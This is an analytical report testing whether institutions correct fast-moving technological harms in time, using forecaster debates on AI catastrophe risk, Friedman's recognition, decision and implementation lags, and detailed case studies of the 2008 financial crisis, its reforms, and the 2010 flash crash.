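# How fast institutions have adapted to fast-moving technological shocks, and what that implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

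## The claim that institutions will respond in time, and how to test it

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe range from far below one per cent to more than half. People at the low end often give several reasons, one of which is that institutions will notice and correct dangerous problems with AI before those problems become catastrophic. This report calls that claim the adaptation premise. An institution here is a government, regulator, court, international body, market or company acting as an organisation.

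The premise that institutions will respond in time is a forecast about their behaviour, so their past behaviour is evidence about it. In recent decades they have faced several fast shocks: the financial crisis of 2008, crashes and bank runs at machine speed, social media, the spread of COVID-19, the race for vaccines and economic relief, and the thinning of the ozone layer. They are now responding to AI itself, with rules in the European Union and China and with the American response to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Some of these responses took days and others took decades. To judge whether they support the premise, we need to know how long each took and how fast the harm grew in the meantime.

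### What forecasters expect of institutions

Some forecasters openly rely on this premise. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI worked on their disagreement from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The project used adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to state the other's view fairly and both look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were concerned about AI and were mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

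The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over the course of the study, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the groups doesn't represent wider opinion, because the organisers chose people whose views were far apart. The study is useful because the participants explained their reasons at length in writing; the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

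Most of their written disagreement fell into four areas, one of which was whether society would respond adequately. The sceptics thought it would. They argued that safety would get a great deal of attention by default, and that developers and governments would put up guardrails. They considered governments usually effective at regulation and gave the example of self-driving cars, where regulators had slowed the technology down. A sceptic referred to as James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something bad happens. James reasoned that if a bad event sets off a response, news of that event is not enough to raise the forecast of a worse one. James also described a "warning paradox", in which more worry about AI makes a serious response more likely. The high forecasts of safety researchers were therefore part of the reason James's own forecast was low.

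These arguments vary in quality. Self-driving cars crash in public view, under authorities that already license vehicles and drivers, and it is not obvious that a model running inside a company's data centre resembles them. The warning paradox is a real effect, but if it persuaded everyone to share the sceptic's confidence, the worry that justified that confidence would be gone. The immune system argument is the best of the three because it makes a claim about how institutions behave after harm, which we can check against history.

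The concerned participants answered mostly from history. In their view, past efforts at global regulation had fallen short on climate change and nuclear weapons. The world came close to nuclear war more than once, and proliferation continued despite attempts to stop it, though one participant granted that these attempts had some effect. Regulation tends to come after an incident, often years later. Companies also have an incentive to accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of great wealth, and some may do so because they would keep the reward while everyone bears the risk. The participants expected more such companies, including less careful ones, to enter the field over time.

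The two positions are closer than the medians suggest. Both sides expect institutions to react to incidents. They disagree about whether a warning shot (a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt institutions to act) will come before a catastrophe, and whether institutions will then react quickly enough. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how an escalating series of warning shots would change people's estimates of the risk. Eight of eleven sceptics said they would raise theirs. Of the seven concerned participants who answered, three would raise their estimates and four would lower them, presumably because they expected the warning shots to prompt action. On a question about AI regulation, all eleven concerned participants and six sceptics said they would lower their estimates if the regulation came about, while the other five sceptics would not change theirs.

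Some participants had already changed their forecasts because of policy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates over the two months, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, in part because public attention had made a slowdown of research look more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted having hardly considered it in the original estimate.

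The sceptics' 0.12% estimate also rested on three grounds besides the adaptation premise. They doubted that AI would become capable enough by 2100, and they thought that goals which would lead an AI to kill everyone are rare. They also thought that killing everyone would remain very hard, because people are widely scattered and the logistics would be so large. One sceptic pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian town that can be reached only by air or sea. Each participant gave a single probability for the whole outcome, so we don't know how much the adaptation premise contributed to it, or therefore how far a low estimate should rise if that premise weakens.

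The sceptics' doubts about AI capability also support the claim that institutions will respond in time, because slower AI development would give institutions longer to adapt. The sceptics did expect powerful AI eventually. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, at least in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts from an earlier tournament, held in 2022. It found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that then occurred on four benchmarks, while domain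 experts had given 24.6%. It also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so these errors do not show that the sceptics are wrong about catastrophe. But they do weaken the assumption that institutions will have plenty of time.

Newer forecasts connect the speed of AI progress directly to adaptation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about a disaster less severe than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected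 warning events to lead to protective mandates before the death toll got that high. Such events may well happen, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### Why timely correction might be hard

The worry that law moves more slowly than technology is known as the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* that the gap was widening because science and technology were speeding up while legal and ethical oversight was slowing down. Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, gave a popular account of the problem in The Bridge (2018), citing the author Larry Downes's claim that "technology changes exponentially" while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The pacing problem is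 open to dispute as a universal rule, and it concerns only law, while the adaptation premise also covers markets and companies.

Thierer's own example is the US Department of Justice's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. The case dragged on, rival web browsers became serious competitors without any help from a court, and the eventual settlement fell far short of what the government had wanted. The law was late, but on Thierer's reading the market had largely dealt with the problem anyway. He also suggested that innovators may see a "pacing benefit", since slow rules leave room for useful inventions, though he accepted that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight. A test therefore has to check whether anything else slowed the harm, not only whether the legislature was slow.

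David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* says people know so little early on because a young technology is still changing shape. Its effects show up only as people build products with it, deploy them, scale them up and make them part of social and economic life, and by then a good deal depends on them.

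The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, calls the dilemma in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. A parliament able to pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know early on what to prohibit, and it would still find the technology entrenched later. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and to manage entrenchment as it happens. These remedies have little to do with faster law-making, because part of the delay before a remedy works comes from the design of the technology itself.

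For AI, the same difficulty is now called the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Five months later, a panel of 40 scientists reached much the same view in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

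### Three lags, and what a delay costs

"Too slow" is a vague complaint until somebody says which part of the response was slow. The economist Milton Friedman supplied the standard division in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), where he split the delay in steadying an economy into the time from need to recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Adapted to technological shocks, the parts are these:

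- The recognition lag is the time from the first credible warning or harm until those with power to act accept that there is a problem.
- The decision lag is the time from that acceptance to a binding decision.
- The implementation lag is the time from the decision until it works, including phase-in periods and enforcement.

The total lag is their sum. Friedman made two further points that apply well beyond economics. Automatic mechanisms, such as unemployment payments that rise in a slump, have no recognition lag, because nobody has to notice the slump first. And among the measures that officials choose case by case, he suspected, as a first approximation, that those quickest to adopt are slowest to take effect. A fast decision is therefore poor evidence that the measure will work quickly. For example, a central bank can buy securities at once, but the effect on spending may take a long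 time. Public works take a long time to organise, but they employ people as soon as they begin.

What a lag costs depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose that the harm stands at H₀ when the first credible warning comes, and that it doubles every D days. After t days it has gone through t/D doublings, so its size is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

If harm doubles every D days and the remedy begins to work only after a total lag of L days, the harm will have multiplied by 2^(L/D). For example, if infections double every three days and the response takes seven days to start working, infections will have multiplied by 2^(7/3), or about five.

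Only the ratio L/D matters in this formula, so doubling the doubling time has the same effect as halving the lag. A stopgap, meaning a quick measure under existing powers that limits damage without removing its cause, can therefore be worth having. If it slows the growth, it leaves more time for the rest of the response. The lags add up in the exponent, so a day's delay in drafting a rule multiplies the harm by the same factor as a day's delay from disbelief. Early detection helps less. If the harm becomes irreversible at some level H*, the time available is D × log₂(H*/H₀), and catching the problem when it is half as large adds only one doubling time to the deadline.

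A study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would double about three and a half to six times during a total lag of two years. Harm might grow more slowly than this measure of capability, or it might hardly grow until some ability crosses a threshold and then grow very fast.

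Exponential growth is the wrong model for several important shocks. Epidemics and social networks eventually run out of new people to reach, so their growth slows and the exponential formula overstates the harm from a long delay. Chemicals that thin the ozone layer persist in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage depends on the accumulated stock and continues after emissions fall. In finance, hidden exposure may build for years while visible losses barely change, and then the losses arrive within days. A single catastrophic event does not grow beforehand. If it has the same small chance of happening every month, the accumulated chance rises roughly in proportion to the delay, so doubling the lag about doubles the danger, whereas under exponential growth it would square the factor by which the harm grows.

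### What counts as "in time"

Comparing such different shocks requires the same dates for each. The first credible warning is the earliest in which people with relevant knowledge identified the danger specifically enough for somebody to act on it. The first effective action is the earliest step that slowed or limited the harm, even if it was a stopgap. The structural fix is a lasting change of law, design or incentives that removes or reduces the cause. Announcements, hearings and voluntary pledges count only if they changed what happened.

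Hindsight distorts the first of these dates. Many warnings that look credible come to nothing, and an institution that acted on all of them would waste a lot of effort. A long recognition lag is therefore weak evidence of negligence, but it is still good evidence of how much time passed, which is what matters for the adaptation premise. The choice of cases can also distort the result. Problems that regulators solve early seldom become famous, so a sample of only crises would be biased against institutions. Including the ozone treaty and the 2020 vaccines partly offsets this bias.

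"In time" can mean three things. A response may come before serious harm, so that few people suffer. It may come after many have suffered but before the harm peaks, so that it prevents the worst. Or it may come before the harm becomes irreversible, so that recovery is possible even if the peak has passed. A response can meet one of these standards and fail another, and a stopgap may arrive before the peak while the structural fix comes years after it.

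To prevent an existential catastrophe, institutions need to be in time only in the last sense, because such a catastrophe by definition rules out recovery. This makes the adaptation premise easier to satisfy, since institutions could respond well after the first serious harm from AI and still be in time. But a past crisis from which institutions recovered supports the premise only to the extent that AI would also leave an interval between serious and irreversible harm, and only if that interval were longer than the total lag.

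## The 2008 financial crisis: new instruments, ignored warnings and a decade of reform

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and became the worst since the Great Depression. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2009, published its findings in January 2011. By then, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

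Finance ought to be a favourable case for the adaptation premise. Supervisors had permanent staff inside the largest banks, central banks could lend without waiting for a legislature, and an investor who spotted the problem early could make a fortune from it. Even so, regulators and most investors disregarded the warnings for years. The emergency response took weeks once it came, but some of the lasting reforms remain unfinished.

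### How mortgage losses turned into a run

Banks used to keep the mortgages they made, so a bank that lent carelessly lost its own money. With securitisation, a lender instead sells its loans to a firm that pools thousands of them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The firm usually divides the pool into layers, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. If the lower layers cover the first $20 million of losses on a $100 million pool, investors at the top lose nothing until losses pass that amount. Credit rating agencies, which grade the safety of bonds, gave the top layers their best grade, triple-A.

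This works as long as borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or divorce, but much less well when house prices fall across the country and many borrowers default together. Wall Street deepened the problem with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled the riskier layers of many mortgage securities and divided the new pool into layers again. Suppose a CDO holds only layers that absorb losses between 5% and 10% of their pools. If every pool loses 10%, each of those layers is worthless, and so is the entire CDO, including its triple-A-rated part.

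A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond or loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own the bond or loan, and before the crisis the seller did not have to hold money in reserve. The insurance group AIG sold protection on $79 billion of mortgage securities through such swaps, according to the Commission. Banks also bundled swaps into "synthetic" CDOs, which contained no mortgages but let investors bet on the same mortgages several times over.

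The older weakness was short-term wholesale funding: large loans from other financial firms, due within days. Investment banks, which trade securities and have few insured depositors, relied heavily on the repurchase agreement, or "repo". The bank sells a security and promises to buy it back the next day for slightly more, which amounts to an overnight loan with the security as collateral. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. By one measure, some of its rivals held $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out that capital.

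Repo lenders also ask for collateral worth more than the loan. If they lend $98 against $100 of securities, a firm with $2 billion of its own money can hold $100 billion of securities. If lenders become worried and lend only $80, the same $2 billion supports only $10 billion, and the firm has to sell the other $90 billion quickly. Its sales push prices down, which weakens every other firm that holds the same securities and worries their lenders.

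When borrowers began to default in large numbers in 2007, swaps and CDOs had made it very hard for outsiders to tell which firms would bear the losses. Overnight lenders did not need to find out, because they could decline to renew their loans. Bank depositors had behaved the same way before deposit insurance, but the lenders in this run were professionals. Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, later told Congress that the crisis was at its core a global financial panic set off by concentrated housing losses.

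### The warning of 1998 and the law of 2000

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, made an early attempt to examine part of this system in May 1998, when it requested public comment on derivatives traded privately, outside an exchange, including swaps. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) noted that the face value of outstanding interest-rate and currency contracts had reached $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The agency asked whether the exemptions it had granted in 1993 still made sense, and whether dealers should face rules on capital, record-keeping and reporting. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restriction would require further consultation.

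The CFTC's concept release met fierce resistance, even though it was only a set of questions. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected at once. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body, argued in *SIA Submits Comments to the CFTC on the CFTC's Concept Release* (1998) that the agency had no jurisdiction over swaps. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, went to Congress to oppose bills that would restrict the agency. In *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), she told a House committee on 24 July that one of them would stop the agency from acting in a market emergency. Six days later, she gave a Senate committee the same warning about a draft from the Treasury.

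Within two months, in September 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had borrowed heavily and held enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 firms to put in about $3.6 billion to save it. The consultation was still open, because the CFTC (1998) had twice extended the deadline, finally to 13 October. The near-collapse was an almost ideal warning, because it was alarming, cost the public little, and was directly relevant to the consultation. Congress responded that October by freezing the CFTC's rule-making on swaps until the following spring. In December 2000 it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most privately traded derivatives from federal and state regulation.

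A binding decision came 31 months after the warning, but it moved away from a remedy, so any later regulator would first have to get the law repealed. Dividing the delay into recognition, decision and implementation lags does not fit this case, because it assumes that a decision moves towards a remedy.

Credit default swaps then grew very fast. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, first published figures for them in 2005. Their total face value was $6.3 trillion at the end of 2004 (Langton, *OTC derivatives market expands*, 2005). Three years later it was $58 trillion, after rising 36% in the last six months alone (BIS, *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2007*, 2008). That is a ninefold increase, or a doubling about every eleven months. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, since it is the sum insured and many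 contracts cancel each other out, but it is the best official measure of how quickly this unsupervised market was spreading.

It is debatable how relevant the 1998 warning was to the 2008 crisis. The contracts that the CFTC counted were mostly bets on interest rates and currencies, and credit default swaps were still new. Three of the four commissioners who dissented from the inquiry's report, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, held in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that derivatives other than credit derivatives did not contribute meaningfully to the crisis. Wallison (2011), the fourth, went further in *Dissenting Statement*, arguing that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of its swaps, and that Lehman Brothers' default on its own swap obligations caused no significant losses elsewhere. His point about Lehman is a good one, but his point about AIG proves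 less, because the government committed more than $180 billion to prevent the knock-on losses that he says did not occur.

The warnings about mortgages were later but far more specific. In September 2004 executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but they kept making them. Regulators heard similar warnings from many sources. In *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* (2011), the blogger Calculated Risk recalled telephoning regulators in 2005 and hearing in confidence that political appointees were blocking attempts to tighten lending standards. This is one person's memory of anonymous conversations, but it fits the Commission's main example of failure. The Federal Reserve alone had the power to set prudent standards for all mortgage lenders, but did not use that power. It adopted such rules in July 2008,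 after the loans they would have prevented had failed.

### Why markets did not correct the problem

Investors had strong reasons to look closely at what they were buying, but credit ratings, the most widely used private measure of risk, were badly wrong. In 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and 83% of them were later downgraded. Moody's was paid by the firms whose securities it rated. PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground* noted that the inquiry's majority and its three dissenting members had similar views on the ratings.

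Market prices were no better as a warning for most of the period. Hennessey and colleagues describe how credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to risky borrowers, narrowed for years before 2007 on everything from mortgages to commercial property. Default protection on the big American banks was close to its cheapest in early 2007, and bank shares peaked that February. An index of swaps on subprime mortgage securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit) did fall sharply in the first two months of 2007, half a year before the wider credit markets seized up. Investors in banks could see that index, but few concluded that the banks were in danger.

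A few people saw the problem and made a great deal of money from it. The hedge fund manager John Paulson bought swaps on subprime securities and earned about $15 billion for his firm and its investors in 2007. Michael Burry, who ran a smaller fund, began buying such swaps in 2005. Wallison wrote that it was unclear whether any of the hundreds of experts the Commission interviewed had been confident enough of a crisis to bet real money on one. This is hard to accept as a claim about mortgages, because the Commission interviewed both Paulson and Burry. It is more defensible as a claim about the whole financial system, since investors could bet against subprime bonds without expecting Lehman to fail.

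In a textbook market, bets like these would have pushed down the price of mortgage securities, made new ones harder to sell and so cut off the supply of bad loans. That didn't happen, partly because a house can't be sold short (borrowed, sold and bought back later at a lower price), and for years there was no easy way to short a subprime bond either. Swaps let pessimists bet against the bonds, but each swap needed someone to take the other side, and banks found those investors by packaging the swaps into synthetic CDOs with triple-A ratings. Each pessimist's trade therefore created a new investment in the same mortgages and increased the total losses if the pessimist was right.

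Waiting was also expensive. A swap buyer pays fees every year until the default comes, and Burry had to stop clients from withdrawing their money while the fund was losing. Most investors who knew something was wrong could simply sell, which cost less than betting on a default. The Commission found that large firms sampled the loans they were buying, knew that a significant share fell short of the lenders' own standards, and sold securities made from them without telling investors. Pay depended on making deals rather than on how the loans turned out. Some people therefore knew of the danger well before August 2007, and most of them used that knowledge to pass the risk to others.

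### Was the crisis avoidable?

The first conclusion of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) was that the crisis was avoidable. It announced its report under the words "Warning Signs Were Ignored". The majority rejected the defence that regulators had lacked power. It said the SEC could have required more capital at the investment banks and the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup, but neither did. It added that regulators could have asked for any authority they lacked.

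Only six of the ten commissioners signed this, the six whom Democratic leaders in Congress had appointed. Hennessey, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed*, listed Brooksley Born among them. The finding that the law of 2000 was "a key turning point" therefore came partly from the official who had lost that fight. It may still be right, but the vote does not independently confirm the warning.

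Hennessey and colleagues disputed the majority's account by pointing out that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia had housing bubbles too, some larger than the American one, and that banks failed in European countries with stricter rules. They put a worldwide glut of cheap credit first among ten causes and thought that neither "too little regulation" nor "too much" could explain the crisis. Wallison blamed US housing policy, which he said had pushed lenders to lower their standards until 27 million mortgages, half of the national total, were subprime or otherwise risky. The majority answered that the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed Wall Street into risky loans, and that their loans defaulted much less often than comparable ones securitised by other firms. The international comparison is also a problem for Wallison's explanation, though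 he replied that housing losses in the other countries were small.

Which account is right matters little for the adaptation premise. If the majority is right, institutions with warnings and legal powers chose not to act. If Wallison is right, government policy created the hazard, and nobody can be expected to foresee such a crisis because, in his words, policymakers "cannot legislate prescience". The three-member dissent may be the most worrying, because it implies that a dozen national regulators working under different laws missed the same problem at the same time, and that having many regulators gave much less protection than one would expect.

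### From "contained" to the rescue

Officials were slow to accept what was happening even after the losses began. When two Bear Stearns hedge funds full of mortgage securities collapsed in June 2007, the Federal Reserve thought them "relatively unique". All that summer its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. In March 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said he was comfortable with the investment banks' capital days before Bear Stearns collapsed. The Treasury did not understand the full condition of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until August, a few weeks before taking them over.

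Events then moved quickly. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG the next day with emergency lending powers dating from the Depression. Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for help on 18 September. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October that authorised $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Treasury soon judged that buying assets would take too long and used the money to buy shares in banks instead, making the first payments before the end of October.

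The lags varied widely. Recognition took three to four years counting from the internal and public warnings of 2004 and 2005, or 15 months counting from the collapse of the hedge funds. The decision then took 15 days, and the money reached banks within another four weeks. The Commission criticized even this phase. It thought that saving Bear Stearns, letting Lehman fail and then saving AIG had added to the panic, and that officials improvised because they did not know how the firms depended on one another. In August 2008 the New York Fed was still trying to learn what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts posed to other firms.

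A much more favourable reading of the same events is that emergency action prevented a second Great Depression. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi made the best-known estimate, first in 2010 and again in 2015, by running a statistical model of the US economy with and without the government's measures. In the 2015 version, output without the measures would have fallen by almost 14% from peak to trough, compared with an actual fall of about 4%. Unemployment would have peaked at nearly 16% rather than 10%, and about 17 million jobs would have been lost, roughly twice the actual number. Blinder and Zandi attributed more of the difference to the financial measures than to the fiscal stimulus.

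These figures come from a model fitted to data from ordinary decades, and they depend on an assumption about how much worse credit conditions would have become without the rescue. Critics such as the economist John Taylor objected that such an exercise assumes its conclusion. The precise numbers deserve little trust, but it is much easier to believe that the rescue helped, because the panic was a shortage of lenders and the Federal Reserve can lend dollars without limit. Few other kinds of harm have a remedy that officials can produce in any quantity on the same day.

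By the standards set out earlier, institutions failed to act before serious harm occurred but probably acted before irreversible harm did. The recovery was still slow, and American employment did not regain its previous peak until 2014.

### The long reform

Congress passed the structural reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure and just over twelve years after the CFTC's request for comment. The Act brought swaps under regulation, created an agency to protect borrowers and gave the authorities a procedure for closing large failing firms. Wallison complained that Congress had not waited for the inquiry it had commissioned, which reported six months later. Lawmakers usually face this trade-off after a crisis. If Congress had waited, the public anger that made the law possible might have faded.

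Much of the Act directed agencies to write rules. GlobalCapital's *CFTC Details Areas Of OTC Rule-Making* reported that the CFTC alone had identified 30 areas for rules on privately traded derivatives. The first requirement to pass standard swaps through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both, took effect in March 2013. The Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit, became fully binding in 2015. By the law firm Davis Polk's count, agencies had finished about two thirds of the nearly 400 required rules by the law's fifth anniversary. The SEC's rules for dealers in swaps on single companies, which include the classic credit default swap, did not apply until late 2021.

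A delay this long would have been disastrous while the market for credit default swaps was doubling every eleven months. But the market shrank after the 2008 crash, which gave regulators time. The face value of the swaps had roughly halved by the end of 2010. In the earlier formula's terms, the lag was very long but the harm had stopped growing, so waiting did little additional harm.

Slow rule-making gave opponents time to weaken the reforms. In 2014 Congress repealed most of a provision that would have moved riskier swaps out of insured banks. In 2018 it raised the asset level at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. That left out Silicon Valley Bank, which suffered a run in 2023 (see the next section). Regulators relaxed the Volcker rule in 2019 and 2020. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) eased a limit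 on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital.

The international part of the reform has taken longest. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, issued its first post-crisis capital standards, Basel III, in 2010 and completed them in 2017. American regulators adopted most of the early part in 2013 but have not adopted the final part. They proposed it in July 2023, but banks opposed it heavily. On 19 March 2026 they withdrew that plan and proposed a new package, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) called a second full attempt. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the package was still at the proposal stage in mid-June, almost 18 years after Lehman failed. It would reduce requirements slightly, though the agencies say capital would stay substantially above its pre-crisis level (RegAlert, *Agencies request comment on proposals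 to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026).

The reforms have not been undone. Large banks have much more capital to absorb losses than in 2007. They came through the shock of 2020 intact, but central banks helped so much that it is hard to say how much the extra capital contributed.

### Self-regulation, then and for AI

The belief that markets correct themselves and that financial firms can police themselves did a lot to lengthen the recognition lag. The Commission wrote that this belief was largely why regulators had stopped keeping watch. Executives had argued that the instinct for self-preservation would keep a large firm from taking fatal risks. Even the SEC's supervision of the big investment banks was voluntary. Cox ended it on 26 September 2008, saying that the previous six months had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

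Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, applies this history to AI in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). He argues that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. The question is now practical because, as Lawfare reported, the Treasury Secretary helped develop a proposal for a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under SEC supervision.

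The crisis most strongly supports Steele's case against firms that supervise themselves or can opt out of supervision. It is weaker evidence against a body like FINRA, which has compulsory membership and a public agency above it. The longer history of such bodies still supports Steele. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that gaps in the brokers' self-regulation led Congress to widen the SEC's powers over it in 1975, and that authority has since shifted from the private body to the SEC. FINRA's predecessor dated from 1939, so that correction took 36 years.

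Oxford Law Blogs (2026) gives a reason to expect digital technology to be harder to regulate than finance. After 2008, financial supervisors shared the aim of financial stability, whereas governments that regulate digital services have conflicting aims for privacy, competition and free expression. This difficulty is less severe for an AI catastrophe, which every government wants to avoid. However, every government also wanted to avoid a banking collapse in 2006, and hardly any expected one.

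## Shocks at machine speed: the 2010 flash crash and the 2023 bank run

In 2008 Congress took about two weeks to authorise a rescue of the banks, which is fast for a legislature. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw more than 80% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in two days. The 2010 crash was over before any committee could have met, and officials had only a weekend to respond to the bank run. The damage was limited in both cases, largely because somebody had already prepared the response.

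### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets that day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5%. Buyers were becoming scarce. Traders measure this by depth, the value of standing offers to buy. When depth is low, the same sale pushes the price down further. The worst-affected market was the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Its depth had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

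SEC and CFTC staff spent almost five months reconstructing what followed, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted the summary of their joint report. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, though it had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

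The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many contracts but hold very few for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41 p.m. Their selling raised the trading volume, and the algorithm sold faster because its pace depended on volume. The price dropped 3% in four minutes. By then the high-frequency firms were mostly trading with each other, and in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Depth fell to $58 million, less than 1% of its morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

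At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's Stop Logic system halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It does this when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level) and push the price outside a set range. Some sellers held back during the pause, and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the end of its order doesn't explain the recovery. One event can't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

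The pause in the whole E-Mini market had given buyers time to return, but in a separate crisis in individual shares, uncoordinated pauses by trading firms removed buyers and made things worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. The systems stopped at about the same time, and a significant number of firms then withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody had expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close.

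Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the markets doubted the official account. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders on the day of the crash and intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. The authorities took five years to name him publicly, but Stop Logic had worked without a diagnosis of the cause.

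### Why the market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger

The United States already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading in all shares and share-index futures after a large fall. Exchanges introduced them in October 1988, a year after the Dow lost almost 23% in a day. A presidential task force had argued that planned halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

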